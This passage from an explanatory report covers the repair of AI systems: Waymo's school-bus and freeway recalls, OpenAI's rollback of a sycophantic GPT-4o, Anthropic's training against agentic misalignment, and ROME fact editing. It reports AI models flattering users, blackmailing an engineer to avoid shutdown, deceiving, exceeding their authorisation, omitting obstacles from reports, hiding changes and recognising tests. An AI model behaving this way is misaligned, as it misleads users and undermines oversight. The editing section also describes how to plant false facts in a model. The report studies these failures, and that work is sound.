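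The team distinguished two standards. The weaker one requires only that overall accuracy does not fall. The stricter one requires that no image in the category under repair goes from right to wrong. (Even this allows regressions in other categories.) They tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each:

| Category under repair | Overall accuracy maintained | No regressions in the category |
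|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No |
| Cars seen from the front or back | Yes | Yes, with a small gain in accuracy |
| The same, but rare in the training data | Yes | Yes, with an even smaller gain |

Partly hidden cars were probably harder because an obstacle can cover any part of the car. When the team allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the number of repairs dropped to as few as zero or one, and some searches returned nearly unchanged weights.

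These successes may also be partly luck. The team adjusted the settings by hand and reported the results with the fewest regressions on the test images, so regressions might appear on new images. They accept that nobody can guarantee there will be none on unseen data, but argue that protecting the images a customer already knows about is still worthwhile.

Checking more images did not help as expected. The search gives each candidate a score, which includes

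$$\alpha \times \frac{\text{sampled images still right}}{\text{sampled images}}.$$

Raising α, the weight on avoiding regressions, reduced both regressions and repairs. When the team doubled the sample from 500 images to 1,000, regressions went up. The team suggests this happened because each regression counts for less in a larger sample. With α at 6, one regression subtracts 0.012 points in a sample of 500 and 0.006 in a sample of 1,000. This can't be the whole explanation, because a sample twice as large should also catch about twice as many regressions.

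The search score also gives equal weight to every corrected image, so the search tends to correct mistakes that are easy to fix or that resemble many others. A rare mistake may go uncorrected even if it matters most to the customer. The team calls for methods that take importance into account. DISTRREP, one of the sixteen methods in the 2026 comparison, already does this by prioritising the riskiest mistakes, but someone still has to decide which mistakes are riskiest.

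## A robotaxi recall: repairing school-bus behaviour in service

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for school buses but drove on too early. Waymo repaired this behaviour without a fixed set of test inputs like those used to score laboratory repairs, and a year later regulators are still asking whether the repair worked.

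### A software update that made stopped cars move

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the rollout took place in mid-September. Waymo described the result in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, as blocking it or another priority vehicle. Those cars then drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

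The instruction to keep out of the way predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Suppose the old method usually predicted that a stopped bus would stay put, and the new one more often predicted that it was about to pull out. The new predictions might even be more accurate on average. An engineer who tested the prediction method alone could then have recorded an improvement and missed the harm, which appears only when the rest of the system acts on the prediction.

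Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and passed it before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. The two accounts may describe the same event. A news report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. By then, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

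Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and the fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November. It decided on a recall in December, after comparing its record with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the report, so none had to go to a garage.

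### What the fix changed, and whether a network was at fault

Waymo says it changed the software's priorities so that getting out of the way no longer ranks above staying still for a school bus with active signals. The company also mentions other improvements around school buses, but not a return to the old prediction method. If the new method is still in place, changing the priorities may be a sound choice because the rule applies even when the prediction is wrong, though the car must still detect that the signals are active.

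Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form, and nothing else in the report attributes the defect to a neural network. Waymo certainly develops networks that predict what road users will do. In *MotionLM* (2023), Seff, Cera and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, describe one that predicts the paths of several road users much as a language model predicts words. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) lists predicting other road users' behaviour among the tasks of the large model behind the company's driving system. Neither publication identifies what changed in August 2025, and the ranking of priorities could be ordinary code. The case is therefore evidence about repairing a system that contains networks, and it may reveal little about repairing weights.

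### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix reached the whole fleet, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.

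At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on a wide, undivided street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hit.

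This failure had a different cause from the one given in Waymo's recall report. The car stopped correctly, then acted on a wrong answer from a human assistant, whom it had queried because it was uncertain about the signals. It had not itself determined that it was in the way. The repaired rule may have worked as intended, because it applies only to buses with active signals and the assistant had reported that this bus had none.

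The assistant was meant to be a safeguard, like the officers who review face-search matches. A reviewer's mistake usually lets an existing error through, but the assistant's mistake set a safely stopped car in motion. Engineers could reduce the risk by accepting a "yes" immediately and keeping the car stopped, but requiring a second person or a fresh look at the camera images before acting on a "no". Cars would then wait somewhat longer behind buses whose signals are off.

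Waymo repaired a defect, a bad ranking of priorities that the August release had exposed. The repair makes it rarer for a car to pass a school bus while children are getting on or off, but it does not eliminate that hazard, because a misread stop arm, a slow reaction or a mistaken assistant can also cause it.

### What the recall query establishes

Austin's school district doubted the repair almost immediately. In a November 2025 letter, it listed 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those cars may not have had the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. More incidents followed in January, and Talk1370 (2026), an Austin radio station, reports that the NTSB added another,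 from 25 March, to its investigation. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, had already concluded that the recall did not fully solve the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA, the vehicle regulator, opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation took place after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

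Opening a query does not mean the regulator has found that the fix failed. The regulator also wants to know what caused the later incidents, and the January case shows that at least one had a cause outside the software described in the recall. From the start, the investigation covered passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm, as well as the behaviour in the recall.

The fix could also have made incidents much less frequent even though most of them came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when the fix was completed, and nearly a year has passed since then, including roughly nine months of school. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 3.

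Waymo's reply is weak evidence too. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts on it, and the first known event led to no citation, although Waymo's own monitoring detected it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A count of violations from Waymo's own recordings, alongside the number of stopped buses its cars met, would be much more informative. NHTSA requested the number of stopped buses met by each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

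### How many school buses are enough?

The number of encounters matters because it limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose that each encounter with a stopped school bus has the same probability *p* of ending in a violation, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through *n* of them without a violation is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

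$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a claim of at most one violation in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. A run of 10,000 without a violation supports only a claim of at most three in 10,000. If one violation occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and Waymo would need about 47,000 encounters in total. A fleet that met 3,000 stopped school buses a week would need ten weeks of school to reach 30,000 encounters, or about sixteen to reach 47,000.

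The calculation assumes that every violation is detected. If the company detects only half of them, a record with no known violations limits the rate of detected violations to 3/*n*, and the true rate could be as high as 6/*n*. The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent. A car that passes the same stop every morning meets the same bus on the same street, often in the same light, so 100 mornings there provide much less evidence than encounters at 100 different stops. Encounters in Phoenix also provide little evidence about a city where buses look different or mornings are darker.

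Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. By then the Austin district had counted about two dozen incidents, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. With no collisions in 30 illegal passes, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of a collision per pass. The real risk is probably much lower, but the main evidence for that is Waymo's statement that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymos, but one morning can't establish whether Waymos or human drivers do this more often. That also requires counting how often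 each encounters a stopped school bus.

### Rarer failures need impossible amounts of driving

Violations around school buses are frequent enough for a large fleet to measure, but deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. This would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, or about two years and eight months at the two million miles a week that Waymo had reached by October 2025. Larger fleets have therefore shortened the time needed since 2016, but the system must still stay the same and cause no deaths throughout.

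Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had made the argument for software in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They discuss systems, such as airliners, that are required to have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a test to demonstrate this would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

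They also worked out what an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate should expect from a clean record. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *s* hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A fleet that had completed 30,000 school-bus encounters without a violation would have only an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one. An observer who starts with other evidence, such as a proof or a good record of similar systems, can justify more confidence, but that confidence depends partly on the other evidence and is no stronger than it.

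### Why a repair can reset the count

A clean safety record applies to the software version that produced it. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school-bus problem. During those miles, the cars had encountered school buses only with the old prediction method, so the record could not show how the new method would interact with the rule about blocking traffic.

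The strict response is to reset *n* to 0 after every change, but a company that updates its software often could then not support any claim about rare failures. A fleet that needs ten weeks to collect its 30,000 encounters but receives new software every month would never finish. Resetting would also penalise safety fixes, since the company would lose its evidence each time it removed a defect.

Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show that a change does not affect the relevant behaviour. In conventional software, they might show that the braking code never calls the function they edited. This is much harder in a network, as the regressions in laboratory repairs show. Engineers can also replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions and examine every case where the decisions differ. Replay is fast and would probably catch many regressions, but it becomes less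 reliable once the new version moves differently from the car in the recording, because a simulator must then estimate how other road users would have reacted.

Waymo must have relied largely on methods like these for its fix. The first installations came only six days after the decision to send it out. The company reports "successful validation" in between but doesn't describe it, and six days of driving could hardly have supplied 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses. Waiting for that many encounters would have been worse, because every car in the fleet would have kept the known defect in the meantime.

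### Restricting the cars before the fix exists

Another way to gain time is to keep the cars away from the situation they can't handle. Austin's schools asked for this in their November letter. Topka (2025), the head of the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped or would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. The incident of 12 January took place at pick-up time on a school day, so if Waymo had stopped driving in Austin at those hours, it had resumed by then. Such a restriction would be easy to design because school buses run to a timetable, but it would take the cars out of service for much of the rush hour. Some passengers would also travel with human drivers instead, who pass school buses too.

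In 2026 Waymo did restrict its cars over two other hazards, before it had a full repair for either:

| Hazard | First event in the recall report | Restriction | Software fix | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 5–17 November 2025 | Most known incidents |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development at the time of the recall | Car stuck in Atlanta, 20 May |
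| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After a review began on 20 April, and again from 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 | Three cars in a closed zone, 5 November |

The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio. An empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in, and the water swept it into a creek. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an interim remedy of weather-related controls and map changes, meant to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

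A month later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and another empty car got stuck. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued its flash-flood alert. A restriction works only if somebody or something recognises the forbidden conditions in time. Waymo then suspended service in several cities, a cruder restriction that needed no such judgment. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that service returned to Atlanta after a week.

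Waymo ended its first restriction on freeway driving too soon. After six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation resembles the school-bus defect, in which the software also put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one.

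The fix for the freeway defect changed that ranking, improved the recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the cars pose "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well.

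According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its remedy is not ready. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

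A restriction protects people while it lasts, but it also prevents the company from gathering evidence that a fix works. Cars that stay off freeways can neither fail nor succeed in construction zones there, so a month without failures under a restriction doesn't show that the problem is fixed. Waymo can still gather some of this evidence because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The specialists can take over before a mistake becomes dangerous, and each takeover can be recorded as a failure. California will lift its ban only when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the deficiencies.

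## Repairing language models: rollback, retraining and edits to single facts

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. The operator of a chat assistant has fewer such restrictions available, because users can raise any subject at any time, but it can usually restore the previous version within a day or so. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made the assistant flatter people.

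### How an update taught a model to flatter

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it praised users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem, partly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people were using it each week.

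The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training program scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

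An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give them 4 and 9. The total depends on how much weight the main signal has:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 6.75 |
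| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

A change that lowers the main signal's weight by 0.05 leaves the honest answer ahead, so an engineer who tested two such changes separately would have approved both. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the required tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

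A deeper weakness of the trial with users was its reliance on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are close to the signal that had caused the trouble. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, it scores as an improvement on these measures, and a larger trial would only have made the wrong conclusion more certain. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

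Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

### Why rollback came before repair

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without changing the weights. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

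OpenAI had already restored the old version when it published its first account, but it was still testing fixes. Its second account explained the reward signals, though only as an "early assessment". OpenAI could roll back knowing only that the previous version behaved better. To repair the new one, it would have had to work out which of several combined changes mattered, retrain, and then devise a test for sycophancy, since it did not yet have one.

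The rollback also removed any improvements the update had made. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before April, so the old version may well have had a milder form of the same defect.

Afterwards the company added sycophancy to its release tests. It also promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. Until then, it had used its measurements of deception mainly to track progress.

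### Teaching the answer or teaching the reason

A rollback doesn't help if every earlier version has the defect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in roughly this position with a defect it calls agentic misalignment. In fictional test scenarios, AI agents from several companies sometimes took harmful actions to reach their goals or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer after reading in company emails that he was about to decommission them and was having an affair.

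Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to train this out. They concluded that the cause was mostly a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When the model was placed in an unfamiliar role as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about AIs that misbehave. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

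The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like the test. The researchers generated thousands in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to compete with a rival system for all the region's repairs, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers kept only the responses in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

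| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows contain the same kind of scenario and the same decision, but in the third the assistant discusses why the unethical option is wrong, while in the second it often just ignores that option.

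In the last row, a human user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the training data are quite unlike the test. Yet the model matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the final step of producing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

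Training on scenarios like the test had a further drawback, which the table does not show. It lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of the audit. The same pattern appeared in released models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. (The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.)

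A repair of this kind can therefore leave an operator worse off, because the defect remains in other situations and the test that first revealed it no longer detects it. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single known trick for getting round a model's rules.

In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were about blackmail. The benefits of such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to undo them.

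### Conflicting evidence on how far retraining carries over

Other researchers have found similar effects with smaller models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explain their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. The Decoder reports in *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* that harmful behaviour on tests of agentic misalignment fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another.

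In another experiment, the same team fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Before this, one copy had read documents that attributed these tastes to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. What a model learns from examples does not depend on the examples alone, which may be why training on good behaviour without reasons achieved so little in Anthropic's tests.

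OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Training on documents about good AIs rather than bad ones made little difference on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments used different documents, models and later training, so each result may be right for its own setup. Li and colleagues did not test their method against reinforcement learning, which might erase its effect.

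In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the repair work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked on one of ten defects, including deception and sycophancy. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it in runs of about half an hour on a single processor, and kept improving it against public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

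The "well-characterized" in the title is an important restriction, because an agent can improve a score only if someone has defined it. These defects already had good benchmarks, whereas OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, so the team was presumably judging models that had already received the better kind of training.

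The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some ways of training carry over much further than others, but they did not show that any carries over everywhere. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would still cause harm. In later work on simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act on their behalf. None of these is blackmail, and a lower blackmail rate would not have predicted them.

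### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Retraining can improve one behaviour and worsen another. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

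NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. These changes could have a common cause, since a model that has learned to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle is a rule. OpenAI has not published figures showing how large the changes were.

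OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 fits the promise it made after the sycophancy episode, since it let behaviour block a release, but cancelling a release does not repair the model. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the model's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Failure to report honestly was one of the two weaknesses that had stopped GPT-6.1.

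The same report notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any test result harder to interpret. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores are more useful for comparing two versions than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

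### Changing one fact in the weights

Some defects are much smaller than a tendency to flatter or deceive. A model may name the wrong author for a book, or a chief executive who has since resigned. Retraining a model with billions of weights to correct one name seems excessive, and rolling back to an earlier version would bring back older facts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a single fact directly in the weights, an approach called knowledge editing or model editing.

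The best-known method for editing single facts is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Feed-forward layers, which make up much of a language model, each contain two weight matrices. The first turns the model's current representation of a word into a list of numbers, which ROME treats as a key, *k*. The second, *W*, turns the key into another list, the value *v* = *Wk*, which the model adds to its representation of the word. On this view, *W* works like a store that returns facts about the Eiffel Tower when it receives the key for "Eiffel Tower".

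To make the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an engineer proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the model on several short texts that mention the Eiffel Tower, and average the keys at the end of the name. This gives *k*\*.
2. Search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's normal output. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the Eiffel Tower to be.
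3. Change *W* so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\*, while disturbing its output for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ summarises the keys *K* that the layer receives from a large sample of ordinary text. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, called a rank-one update. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), which is *v*\* as required.

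A small example shows what *C* is for. Suppose a key has two numbers, a value has one, and *W* = (2, 1). The key (1, 1) produces 3, and the engineer wants it to produce 13. Ordinary text supplies the keys (1, 0) and (0, 3), so *C* has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (1, 1/9), Λ is 10 ÷ (10/9) = 9, and the update is (9, 1). The simplest alternative is to add 5 to each weight.

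| Key | Original output | Adding 5 to each weight | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 18 | 6 |

Both edits work, but ROME puts most of the change on the first weight because ordinary text uses the second more heavily. With ROME, the squared changes to the two other outputs add up to 90, compared with 250 for the simple edit. They can't be zero, because both keys overlap with the edited one. A key in a real model has thousands of numbers, so two unrelated keys usually overlap much less.

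Like WARP, ROME calculates a change to one layer, but it guarantees less. The formula ensures only that the layer returns *v*\* for the averaged key. In a conversation, the key for "Eiffel Tower" depends somewhat on the preceding words, and the answer also depends on every later layer. The choice of layer is also doubtful, because Hase and colleagues found that the layers where a fact seems to be stored are not especially good places to edit it.

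### How realistic tests lower the success rate

An edited fact should affect some answers and leave the rest alone. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, list four requirements, which the Eiffel Tower illustrates:

- Reliability: asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model says Rome.
- Generalisation: it gives the same answer when the question is worded differently.
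- Locality: it still says that the Louvre is in Paris.
- Portability: it draws the consequences, for example that a visitor to the Eiffel Tower needs to travel to Italy.

Researchers measure locality as the share of unrelated questions on which the old and new models agree. Many studies have not measured portability, which is whether an edit carries over to related facts. This omission matters because a model that said the tower was in Rome but that people visiting it were in France would confuse users.

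Early studies of model editing reported an average success rate of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues tried to correct mistakes that models actually made on common question-answering datasets, and the average success rate was 38.5%.

The main reason was a testing practice called teacher forcing. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. With teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the right answer has three tokens, and the edited model gets the first one wrong. In real use, it continues from its own mistake and will probably produce a wrong answer. In the test, the wrong token is replaced with the right one, the model gets the other two right, and the edit scores 67%. The test also stops after the last correct token, so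 it doesn't catch cases where the model gives the right answer and then contradicts it.

Another common measure, used with the CounterFact dataset, counts an edit as effective if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. An edit that raised "Rome" from 1% to 5% and lowered "Paris" to 4% would pass, even if the model then usually produced some other answer.

### Collapse after many edits

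An operator who corrects facts this way will make more than one edit. Yang and colleagues found that the methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the decline over 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, made in 20 rounds of 100 with MEMIT, ROME's successor. For about ten rounds, the edits worked and the model's scores on standard language tasks held up. The edit success rate and the scores then fell quickly, and almost nothing was left of either by the twentieth round.

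To explain this, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into independent channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Channel *i* multiplies the amount of the pattern *vᵢ* in the input by the channel's strength σᵢ, and writes that much of the pattern *uᵢ* to the output. This is the singular value decomposition, which every matrix has.

The strongest channels mattered most. When the researchers rebuilt the matrices from the strongest channels alone, using 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its original performance, though guessing may account for some of this because several of the tasks have only two possible answers. More convincingly, performance dropped sharply when they added random disturbances to the strongest channels, but hardly at all when they added disturbances of equal size to the weakest. Over the 2,000 edits, the strongest channels gradually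 rotated until they were almost at right angles to their original directions.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters each edit before applying it. It ranks the channels by strength and protects the top *k*, where *k* is the smallest number of channels that make up a chosen share of the total. It then deletes every part of the edit that reads from or writes to a protected channel. Take a matrix with two channels of strengths 10 and 1, and protect the first. If an editing method asks for the change on the left, REVIVE applies the one on the right:

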